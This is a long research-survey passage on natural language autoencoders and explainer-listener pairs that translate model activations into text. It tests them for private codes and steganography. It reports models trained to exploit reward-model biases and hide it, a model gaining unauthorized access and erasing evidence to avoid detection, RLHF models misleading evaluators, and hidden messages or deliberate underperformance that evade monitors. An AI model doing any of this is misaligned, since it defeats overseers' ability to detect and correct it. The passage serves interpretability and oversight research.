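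Their editing experiments also suggest that words keep some of their ordinary meaning for the listener. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they took the explanation of its activation, changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, and had the listener turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between these two activations to the target model's activation. When they added a large enough multiple of the difference, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time and some of the endings were odd. This result would be unlikely if the listener treated "mouse" as an arbitrary signal. Tests that reword the explanations, covered in a later section, also showed little sign of a private code in these pairs.

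The most demanding test was an auditing game. Researchers first trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor had to discover the common motive behind these habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA and no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

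That is a large relative improvement, but the auditors still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA didn't help them find significantly more of the individual habits, and explanations from a pair trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The explainer also began as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the invented study too. The hints that led to successful audits may have come from that knowledge, triggered by an activation related to the subject. Such hints are still useful to an auditor looking for a lead, but they are weaker evidence of what the target model was computing at that moment.

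Anthropic has also used NLAs to estimate how often its models suspect they are being tested without saying so. The explanations showed this suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The contrast is informative, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as how strongly the model believes it is being tested. They counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled explanations showed suspicion, so sampling a different number would have changed the rate.

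Anthropic has since used NLAs regularly in its checks before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, though neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained access rights it shouldn't have had and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

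Demand for tools that translate activations into text is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what they do. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The update, from December 2026, shifts Anthropic's interpretability team from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools in production, but Lindsey doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

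## What do human listeners add, and what do they fail to catch?

With human listeners, the explainer's reward depends on whether real people can use its messages, which rules out codes that only a machine understands. People are much worse at catching a clear, convincing explanation that misdescribes the target model, because they see the message but not the computation behind it.

### Three jobs for people

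People can take part in training as listeners, judges or sources of data. Human listeners replace the machine listener, and the explainer is rewarded when they succeed. Judges compare several explanations of the same decision. People who supply data make guesses or comparisons in advance, and researchers then train a model on this data to replace them.

These jobs need very different numbers of judgements. In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a machine listener to train an explainer on 9,430 bird photographs, with four candidate explanations for each photograph in every round. Human listeners would have had to make 37,720 guesses a round, or 1,886 sittings of 20 guesses each, while human judges would have had to rank 9,430 sets of four. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons. It should take less time than making those comparisons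 separately, because *Beyond Labels* (2026) found that the time people take to rank a set of images grows roughly linearly with the size of the set.

A learned stand-in for human judges needs no new judgements during training, but it needs many beforehand. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had too few human evaluations of computer programs to train one. Instead, they counted a program as correct if it passed the two simplest tests for its task. The results of this rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's.

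Stored judgements can also go out of date. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that an explanation's faithfulness depends on the decisions of one particular model, so researchers can't reuse preferences for other models or later training steps. *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* proposes training a guesser on human data, freezing it, and then training the explainer against it while keeping the explanations close to human ones. Supervised self-play also uses people only as a source of examples, but its listener keeps changing.

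### Choosing models by how quickly people can follow them

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, needed far fewer judgements because they used people to choose among finished models. They trained 500 decision trees to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous and another 500 to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year, and considered only trees above a set accuracy. People then received a tree and an example and worked out the tree's prediction. A tree *M* scored higher the faster they did this:

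$$p(M) \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\ t_{\max} - \bar t(x_n, M)\big),$$

where *t̄* is the average response time for example *xₙ* and *t*ₘₐₓ is a cap. After each quiz, a statistical model estimated the response times of the untested trees from those of similar ones and picked the next tree to try.

Each search used ten quizzes of eight questions, with nine machine-learning researchers for the mushroom dataset and seven for the income dataset, giving about 720 and 560 answers. Response times fell as the searches went on. Practice probably explains little of this, since one person who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. The mushroom search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and the income search with a tree that used the fewest features. A designer who chose one measure of simplicity in advance might therefore have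 picked a good tree for one dataset and a bad one for the other. With so few people, however, the differences weren't statistically significant.

Lage and colleagues had hoped to use crowd workers. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds with one tree, and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds with another that had longer paths. The differences between individuals hid any difference between the trees, and a full search with samples of this size would have cost around $1,000.

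People in these experiments could not reward a false explanation, because the tree they read was the model itself. For a neural network, the researchers propose showing people a small tree that imitates the network near one input. This tree can be quick to read and still misrepresent the network, although they require it to match at least 90% of the network's predictions near that input.

### What a listener infers from a choice of words

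People also consider what a speaker could have said instead. The rational speech acts model, which Teneggi and colleagues build on, describes this in three steps. A literal listener *L*₀ rules out every state *w* in which the utterance *u* is false. A speaker *S*₁ favours utterances that would lead this listener to the right state. A pragmatic listener *L*₁ then reasons backwards from the speaker's habits:

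$$\begin{aligned} P_{L_0}(w \mid u) &\propto \mathbf{1}[u \text{ is true in } w]\,P(w),\\ P_{S_1}(u \mid w) &\propto P_{L_0}(w \mid u)\,P(u),\\ P_{L_1}(w \mid u) &\propto P_{S_1}(u \mid w)\,P(w). \end{aligned}$$

In one example, Bob is thinking of one of three friends. The first has glasses and a hat, the second has only glasses, and the third has neither. Suppose Bob can say only "glasses" or "hat", has no preference between the words, and is equally likely to be thinking of any friend. A literal listener who hears "hat" knows he means the first friend, but one who hears "glasses" gives each of the first two a probability of 1/2.

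When Bob means the friend with both, he therefore weighs "glasses" at 1/2 and "hat" at 1, and says "glasses" one time in three. When he means the friend with only glasses, he always says "glasses". A pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" compares 1/3 with 1 and gives the friend with only glasses a probability of 3/4. Repeating the reasoning once raises this to 5/6.

The calculation starts from literal meaning, so "glasses" can never come to mean the friend with neither glasses nor a hat, which rules out the swapped codes described in the first section. But "glasses" now suggests "glasses and no hat", and a listener understands this only by knowing what else Bob could have said. Pragmatic drift can begin the same way, when a trained listener relies on habits of the explainer that other people haven't had a chance to learn.

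### Training an explainer from preferences

Teneggi and colleagues' explainer receives a fixed classifier's internal representation of an image and sends a short list of claims from a closed vocabulary, each marked yes or no, such as "black wing (yes)". The listener sees only the list and guesses the classifier's prediction *ŷ*. The score of an explanation *u* is

$$\frac{\text{TP} + \gamma\,\text{TN}}{|u|} + \alpha\, P_L(\hat y \mid u), \qquad \gamma = 0.4,\ \alpha = 0.2,$$

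where TP is the number of claims correctly marked yes, TN the number correctly marked no, and |*u*| the total. The first part checks the claims against labels for the image, which came from people or from other models. The second part rewards the listener's success.

Both networks start with random weights. In each round, the explainer produces four explanations per image, and their scores give six preference pairs. The explainer then trains by direct preference optimization (DPO), which lowers

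$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{S(u^+)}{S_{\text{ref}}(u^+)} - \beta \log \frac{S(u^-)}{S_{\text{ref}}(u^-)}\right).$$

Here *S* gives the explainer's probabilities for the preferred explanation *u*⁺ and the rejected one *u*⁻, *S*ᵣₑf is the explainer from the previous round, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred explanation more probable relative to the rejected one, without using any information about why it was preferred. The listener then learns from eight new explanations per image. People could supply the preferences, but in these experiments the preferences came from the formula.

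Under this formula, a false claim can raise the total score, but only in a narrow range of cases. In a list of six claims, replacing a correct "yes" with a false claim lowers the first part by 1/6, or about 0.17. The total still rises if the replacement raises the listener's probability of the right answer by more than 0.83. Two such replacements can never raise the total.

The table shows how often the listener recovered the classifier's prediction. The literal explainer ignores the listener (α = 0), and V-IP is an earlier method that picks the most informative claims one at a time.

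| Images | Possible answers | Claims sent | V-IP | Literal explainer | Pragmatic explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 200 | 6 | 26.17% | 13.49% | 52.76% |
| Objects (ImageNet) | 300 | 12 | 51.05% | 33.72% | 67.10% |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 2 | 4 | – | 84.62% | 98.72% |

V-IP did better than the pragmatic explainer when the lists of claims were longer. On X-rays, the pragmatic explainer's claims were also less accurate than the literal one's. On birds, the pragmatic explainer described photographs of the same species more similarly than the human annotations did. This helps the listener, but a reader learns more about the species than about what influenced the classifier in a particular photograph. A claim can also be true of the bird without having influenced the classifier, and Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't test for that influence.

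In a study with 40 people, participants saw pictures of five species, labelled Bird A to Bird E, and then identified 20 birds from lists of claims alone. One explainer had trained with a simulated listener that preferred claims about the head, colours and patterns. People's overall accuracy improved with the pragmatic explainers, particularly this tailored one, but results for individual species varied widely.

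| Species | Literal: people | Pragmatic: people | Pragmatic: machine | Tailored: people | Tailored: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 6% | 52% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| Wilson's warbler | 44% | 60% | 83% | 36% | 96% |
| Black-and-white warbler | – | 71% | 100% | 94% | 87% |

Teneggi and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that if a machine listener is accurate, people will be too. They chose the species they tested partly because the machine listeners did well on them, and people had only five options while the machines had 200.

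The tailored explainer described Wilson's warbler by its yellow throat, breast, belly and underparts, a description that also fits a goldfinch. Its descriptions of goldfinches mentioned black wings and a black forehead, so the trained listener may have learned to infer a warbler when a description didn't mention them. This is the same inference as the one about the hat, and the participants had seen too few explanations to make it reliably.

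### When people approve of the wrong answer

Comparing explanations is easier than working out a decision from them, but it rewards whatever people find convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a stand-in for them, rate highly. Their models answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. They trained each question-answering model with a stand-in built either from judgements of similar arguments or from general preferences about chatbot answers.

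In the evaluation, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Like the contractors who checked solutions in the prover-verifier experiments, they worked under time limits, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific stand-in | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
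| Questions, general stand-in | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the question-answering set-up. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the stand-ins never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and learned to sound convincing instead. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering,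 its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only the version with the general stand-in and did not repeat the human study, so the size of the effect on people remains uncertain. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

Their criticism weakens the evidence about ordinary question answering, but it makes the experiment more relevant to explanations. A developer can give a judge the missing story, but has no readable record of what the target model computed to give someone judging an explanation. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on whether its answers were actually correct misled people far less often when it was wrong, but this training requires knowing the right answers.

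Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested explanations directly, with reward models in place of people. They asked a language model to choose a pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and told it not to rely on gender stereotypes. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model chose the stereotypical pronoun, chose differently when a neutral word replaced the profession, and never mentioned the profession's influence. Before preference training, the explanation was unfaithful in 13.7% of cases. After training, the rate was 20.8% with one reward model and 13.2% with another, so the effect of training depended on the reward model.

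Ferreira and colleagues then showed the reward model the result of a causal test. If removing the profession changed the answer, they added an admission of bias to the response before the reward model scored it. With the first reward model, unfaithful explanations fell to between 10.7% and 12.3%. This helped little on maths problems where the forbidden cue was a worked solution. It also works only for influences that somebody already suspects and can remove.

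### Asking for predictions instead of approval

It would be better to ask people to predict what the target model will do next. An explanation that credits the wrong cause may be persuasive, but it should lead to bad predictions when that cause changes. People's guesses already reveal more than their ratings. On sentence inference, people reached 58%, which showed that the messages didn't work for them, even if the individual words were readable.

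Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people and two language models predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. This comparison, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also uses, separates what the explanation adds from what the reader could have guessed. Explanations helped both people and models. The weaker model judge gained about 30 points on average and the stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger judge could already predict more answers without explanations. The gains also depended heavily on how the researchers had changed the questions.

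Predictions can also serve as a training reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model's written reasoning if a second model could use it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. They planted a cue, such as a professor's opinion, in some questions. Training improved detection of the cue's influence by 35 points on a measure that balances hits and false alarms. The gain was only 2 points when questions were changed in more varied ways, and the improvement did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer.

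Familiar cases make a poor test, because readers can predict a sensible answer without learning anything about the model. Hase and Potts therefore kept only the varied questions on which the two models disagreed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30. A reader who knew only how the code works would probably not have predicted this.

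On such cases, descriptions from natural language autoencoders didn't help a strong language model predict which edits would matter. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. On new cases, these explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A panel of people could therefore approve or reject the same explainer depending on how much its members already knew.

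Prediction tests also cover only causes that someone can change in the input. If a model behaved well because it suspected a test without revealing it, there may be no edit that removes only the suspicion. Predicting how a changed input would affect the outcome also takes people longer than making a simple prediction, by roughly 9 to 21 seconds in experiments reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019).

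### New people and new words

People who work with one explainer for long can learn its private code, just as a trained listener does. Replacing them regularly would prevent this, since newcomers know only the ordinary meanings of the words. But it would not remove weaknesses that most people share. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model's training, so a new group would probably have been misled too. Replacing people also makes the data noisier. Lage and colleagues got steadier response times by keeping the same people throughout, and they recommend running such studies with the people who will use the models.

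The drawback of that recommendation is that an explanation tailored to one group may fail another. For the X-rays, Teneggi and colleagues trained one explainer for a simulated doctor and another for a simulated patient. The patient's vocabulary merged several medical findings into broader everyday terms, so it could express fewer distinctions. Tailoring can also fail the people it is meant for. Explanations that left out birds' bills, on the assumption that most people find them hard to judge, helped participants recognise goldfinches but made Wilson's warblers harder to identify.

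If people must understand each message immediately, the explainer can convey only ideas they already have words for, which is also the limit with a frozen listener. Teneggi and colleagues let their listener keep learning partly because people may want to discover new patterns from a model. Someone who sees enough examples could learn a new term and use it correctly, but the explainer would never be rewarded for teaching that term if the readers were replaced every training round.

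## How can a private code be detected, and can it then be removed?

Researchers can detect a private code by changing either the listener or the message and measuring how much worse the listener does. No single test finds every kind of code. Paraphrasing is the easiest test to run on large language models, but it can miss codes made of false statements. Removing a code is harder. The only method that has fully worked trained the target model instead of the explainer, and it worked on short artificial stories.

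### Four tests

Tests for a private code have to detect cases like this example from Dingeto. A small target model read a story about Mia, who was in a forest and had a compass. The explainer wrote "A story about Mia at the market carrying a mirror". The listener still reconstructed the activation with a score of 0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The most direct test is to give the messages to people. Anyone who reads this one will say that Mia was at the market, and an experimenter who knows the story will see the problem at once. But people can't write out an activation, so they have to answer a question about it, and the experimenter needs to know the right answer. As with sentence inference, a gap between the trained listener's accuracy and people's may also reflect the listener's familiarity with the dataset, and there is no gap if people reach the right answer for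 the wrong reason.

A second test replaces the listener with one trained separately. If "market" stands for the forest only because the original pair developed that code in training, the new listener will reconstruct an activation about a market and the score will drop. The score will also drop if the new listener is worse in general, so the experimenter should check that it scores well on true claims. The test misses codes that many models can decode, like the strings found by search that also worked on models not used in the search.

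Researchers can also keep the same listener and have another model rewrite the message without changing its meaning. This breaks codes that depend on punctuation, sentence order or choice of synonym. It may not break the code about Mia, because "Mia had a looking glass with her at the bazaar" is wrong in the same way as the original. The test can give false alarms too, since a careless rewrite may drop something the listener legitimately needed.

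The last test changes one claim at a time. If *s*(*m*) is the reconstruction score for a message and *m*₋c is the same message with claim *c* replaced by a false alternative, the listener's dependence on the claim is

$$D(c) = s(m) - s(m_{-c}).$$

Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if this drop exceeds a threshold, usually 0.05. Replacing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and replacing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, so the listener was using both false words. Replacing "Mia", which was true, lowered it by only 0.01. Claim dependence therefore means little until someone has also checked whether the claim is true:

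| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Listener depends on it | Accurate and useful | Possible private code |
| Listener ignores it | Accurate but unused | Misleads only the human reader |

This test can miss a claim that the message makes twice, because the listener can still read the other copy. It also needs precise edits. One commercial model that Dingeto tried as an editor changed the intended claim and nothing else 68.4% of the time. When it failed, it usually rewrote too much, which made claim dependence look about seven times as common as it was. For the results, Dingeto used an open model that made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

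### Rewriting the explanations of language models

To look for private codes in their NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the bullet points in each explanation, paraphrased it, or translated it into French. Each change caused only a small loss in reconstruction, and the loss did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code in phrasing or layout, because translation into French would almost certainly have destroyed such a code.

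Two other rewrites did much more damage, and the damage may have grown late in training. One removed contradictory claims to make the explanation coherent, and the other cut it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, since both rewrites remove information. That is reasonable, but the damage from removing contradictions deserves more attention than they give it. Contradictory claims cannot all be true, so some of the information that helped the listener may have been in false claims.

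Dingeto ran a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 0-to-1 score as in the example about Mia:

| Change to the explanation | Score | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Function words masked | 0.72 | 85% |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 | 83% |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 | 37% |
| Content words masked | 0.04 | 4% |

The listener seems to rely on the meaning of the content words rather than the explainer's choice of synonyms. Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion from 60 conversations. When a model outside the pair rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved by 2.1% of the distance between it and the reconstruction from a different activation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any convention the pair shares concerns word order. A simpler explanation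 is that shuffling English removes some of its meaning for any reader.

In Denamganaï's study, about 5% of the rewrites did far more damage, over 25% of that distance, even though a separate model judged their meaning unchanged. Nothing in the text indicated which rewrites would do this. The rewriting model was also closely related to the model the pair was built from, so the two may share patterns that a less similar rewriter would have revealed.

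### Why surviving a paraphrase does not make a claim true

The rewriting test can show that the listener responds to a message's meaning, but not that the meaning is correct. It compares two messages with the same meaning, so if the original is false, the rewrite is too. For example, if an explainer invents a Portuguese fishing village, a French translation of its explanation will also include the village.

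In Denamganaï's results, the listener's reconstruction error rose more when a true explanation was reworded than when it was made false in nearly the same words. For example, one explanation correctly described a user asking about trademark compliance, and the false version only changed "trademark" to "copyright". On average, false versions like this one increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, and explanations of other activations increased it by 23.86 degrees.

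Deleting claims gives a slightly more encouraging result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim from an explanation hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim related to the text hurt more than removing an unrelated false claim. They describe the listener as a weak check on any single claim because both patterns were noisy.

Šekrst and Geld read the same result less favourably. They argue that if the reconstruction score measured truth, a false claim would lower it equally whether or not the claim was close to the subject. The observed order fits a score that measures closeness to the activation, with true claims doing best because they are usually closest. They also note that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the listener would detect a false claim about what the model was planning.

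### Private codes in stories with known answers

To find out whether false claims carry a code, a researcher needs to know what is true. Dingeto therefore generated stories from a template with five blanks: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Small target models learned to predict these stories, and Dingeto took each activation after the first three blanks had appeared but before the last two. The activation could contain the name, place and object, but not the activity or ending, because the model hadn't processed them yet. A second set of stories, about a marketplace, used different blanks and two templates, and Dingeto varied the position from which the activation was taken.

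The explainer and listener started from a language model with half a billion parameters. They first trained on descriptions of whole stories, then took turns training. The listener learned to reconstruct activations from the explainer's messages, and the explainer learned to imitate its own highest-scoring messages.

Private codes appeared in all five runs, three on the first kind of story and two on the second. Average reconstruction scores were high, between 0.71 and 0.86. For the coded blanks, the share of claims the listener depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

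Some codes used blanks that the explainer could not have filled correctly. In the story about Mia, the explainer wrote that she went on to paint, when she would actually juggle. Replacing "paint" lowered the score by 0.14, the largest drop for any false word in the message. The warm start had trained the explainer to fill in every blank, including two it had no information about, so the words in those two blanks were probably free to carry other information. The explainer also left some of the information in the activation unused. In the marketplace stories, a simple probe could read certain blanks from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, but the explainer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

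Dingeto then replaced the listener with one that had never seen the pair's messages. For the coded blanks, the share of claims that reconstruction depended on fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. Reconstruction still depended on true claims, so the drop wasn't just due to a worse listener. Results were nearly the same when the new listener had learned from descriptions with different sentence patterns and a different order, so the code is unlikely to have been an artifact of the template.

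The swap will be harder to run on real language models. In the stories, the researcher knows the correct descriptions and can train an independent listener on them. For real activations, a new listener would have to learn from another model's guesses or another pair's explanations, and could pick up the same false associations as the old one.

### The audit of a released autoencoder

Dingeto also tested 1,517 specific claims in explanations from the released Qwen NLA. Reconstruction was good, with a score of 0.84, but it depended on only 2.1% of the claims at the usual threshold (1.6% at a stricter threshold and 4.2% at a looser one).

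The true figure is probably higher than 2%, because the test missed a topic known to be present in the activation 72% of the time in a control. Dingeto therefore treats 2% as a lower bound and puts more weight on a comparison between specific facts and the general subject of the text. After correction for chance, probes recovered the specific facts from single activations about 6% of the time and the general subject about 18%. The activation apparently doesn't hold most of the details that the explainer supplies, so an accurate explanation would often have to be vaguer.

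On the released model, these findings agree fairly well with those of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, though the two may seem to conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code and saw true claims matter more than false ones. Paraphrasing does little damage in both sets of results, which suggests that the pair uses ordinary language to convey the general subject and adds details that the listener mostly ignores. A true claim can matter more than a false one on average even if very few specific claims pass a fixed threshold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also included broad claims about a text's theme, which are the most likely to be true, and they studied a much larger target model.

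The separate finding of codes in the artificial stories shows that a reconstruction reward can produce them even after a warm start on accurate descriptions, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models. The released pairs differ in two ways that could matter, since their explainers write free text instead of filling in blanks and train under a KL penalty. But their warm start also taught them to state details they couldn't know, and the rewriting tests might not reveal a code made of such details.

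### Defining a hidden message by who can use it

Steganography is the practice of hiding one message inside another. It is usually detected by comparing a suspicious text with innocent samples, but no one has a trusted collection of innocent explanations. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, instead ask how much a message helps different readers.

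Let *Y* be the answer to some question, *X* the information every reader has and *Z* the message. For a class of readers *V*, let *U*ᵥ be the best average performance that any of them can achieve. The usable information in the message is the improvement it brings,

$$I_V(Z \to Y) = U_V(Y \mid X, Z) - U_V(Y \mid X),$$

and the steganographic gap is the difference between the intended receiver's improvement and that of a comparable reader who doesn't know the code:

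$$\Delta = I_{\text{receiver}} - I_{\text{outsider}}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{outsider}}}{I_{\text{receiver}}}.$$

Suppose the trained listener and the outsider can each guess a film review's label correctly half the time without a message. With the message, the listener is right 95% of the time and the outsider 60%. The listener gains 45 points and the outsider gains 10, so the gap is 35 points, or 78% of the listener's gain.

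Subtracting each reader's score without the message corrects the plain human-machine gap for what each reader could already guess. On sentence inference, the trained listener could guess most answers without the message, so the message can account for only about 20 points of its success rate. A fair comparison would also need people's score without the message.

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models trained to track a series of coin flips in a private code. The most heavily coded model wrote "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. An outsider that had learned none of these words missed 92% of the usable information, while one that had learned only "Sun" and "Moon" missed 29%. When the receiver and the outsider were the same model, the gap was close to zero.

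The size of the gap depends on the question. In another experiment, the researchers used a cipher that scrambled letters but left digits alone. Readers could still use the scrambled reasoning to answer maths problems, but could no longer find its remarks about being evaluated. An explanation of an activation could similarly describe a text's subject in plain language but use a code for whether the model suspects a test.

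The result also depends on the choice of outsider. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and it learned to hint at the right decision through the tone of its summaries. An untrained model picked up these hints at least as well as the trained one, so the measure detected no hidden message. That result makes sense if the outsider stands in for a capable monitor. But if people need to understand the explanation, the outsiders should be people, because they might not understand a convention that all language models share.

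Unlike paraphrasing, this approach doesn't change the message, so it can't mistake lost information for a broken code. But it needs questions with known answers and good estimates of what each reader could achieve. A receiver with information about the test could also deliberately do badly to hide the gap. The approach doesn't test for truth either, because a false statement that misleads the receiver and the outsider equally leaves no gap between them.

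### Changing the explainer or its listener

An obvious way to remove a code is to build one of these tests into training. Several unrelated paraphrasers could reword the explainer's messages before the listener reads them, so that a code based on an unnecessary adjective or an unusual word order would stop earning a reward. The listener could also come from a different model family, or change from round to round. These measures would discourage codes that depend on phrasing, but an explainer that called every forest a market could still get its meaning through a competent paraphraser. Researchers would also lose paraphrasing as an independent check, since they would have trained the pair to pass it.

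Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to close the steganographic gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap in the coin-flip task, mainly by making the coded reasoning usable to the outsider. They also describe an earlier proposal called tandem training, in which a frozen weaker model writes some of the words as the stronger model reasons. The stronger model has to write in a way that the weaker one can continue, which lowers the stronger model's performance. Denamganaï suggests changing the reward so that the explanation must favour a true account over a closely matched false one. This would address truth directly, but someone has to know which account is true.

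Dingeto tried rewarding the explainer of the Qwen NLA for claims that reconstruction depended on, first by training it on its best-scoring explanations and separately by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised the reward, but neither improved the results of the independent audit. Reconstruction depended on 2.0% of claims after reinforcement learning, compared with 2.1% before. The explainer had learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units being scored without making reconstruction depend more on the individual claims. Even if the reward had worked, it would not have been enough, because the listener also depends on the false claims in a private code.

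When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five sampled explanations, the share of false claims fell only slightly, from 74.7% to 68.8%. The judge had few truthful explanations to choose from.

Bazzani and Mossing give an example of how vague explanations became when they penalized false claims throughout training. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary explainer described a student organization at UC Berkeley and a language club at Loyola Chicago. The penalized explainer described an academic event, probably at a university, that involved Korean language or culture. The second description is more accurate and probably closer to what the activation contained, but it is less informative. When the researchers applied the penalty only at the end of training, vagueness rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on their scale.

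### Training the target model

Dingeto had more success changing the target model so that its activations are easier to describe. The first attempt, which trained the target to move its activations closer to their reconstructions, made things worse. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and its reconstruction is (3, 0). The squared error is 16, and training can reduce it to zero by changing the target's 4 to 0, which removes the information the reconstruction missed. Something like this happened at every strength Dingeto tried. Newly trained probes could no longer recover the lost content, although the target predicted text as well as before.

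The method that worked is called RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. The researcher first chooses some content that should stay readable, such as the place and object in a story. During training, simple linear predictors, called heads, try to read this content from the target model's activations. The target and the heads train together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta), y\big),$$

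where θ stands for the target's parameters and φ for those of the heads. The first term is the usual loss for predicting text. The second is the heads' error in reading the correct content *y* from the activation *h*, and *w* sets how much it counts. Because *y* comes from outside the model, the target can't reduce this error by discarding information.

On the artificial stories, separately trained probes could then identify the chosen content every time, and the target's text-prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats. New explainers and listeners trained on these activations described the chosen content correctly almost every time, and both the original and the independent listener depended on those claims. None of the five runs developed a private code.

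It is less clear why the codes disappeared. The heads don't change the reward of the explainer and listener, so the relabelling argument still applies to that pair. The codes probably disappeared because the warm start now works better. If the explainer can read "forest" from the activation, it can learn to say "forest" from the accurate descriptions, and later training doesn't have to give the word another use. In a single test, making only one blank readable prevented codes in all of them, and Dingeto did not identify the mechanism.

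The method worked only partly on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Dingeto chose 64 common content words and trained the model to track which of them had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The probe figures below are ranges over several measurements, and the other figures come from one pair of each kind.

| | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| How well a new probe reads the chosen words (AUC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
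| Words in the explanation that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Words that reconstruction depends on (threshold 0.02) | 48% | 78% |
| Chosen words present in the text that the explanation mentions | 7% | 29% |

Two more RECAP models gave similar results, with 44% to 46% of the stated words true, a large improvement that still left more than half false. The difference between the second and third rows fell only from 42 points to about 33, so the pair probably still relied on some false words. Larger explainers, a direct reward for truth and several other changes did not close the gap between what a probe could read and what the explainer wrote.

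The drop in performance was small for 64 words, at about 0.010 nats, which Dingeto could not distinguish from zero. For 512 words, it was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats. At that size, the first version of the training also failed, although its loss didn't show it. Each word was absent most of the time, so the heads scored well by always predicting "absent", and the activations became no easier to read. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this.

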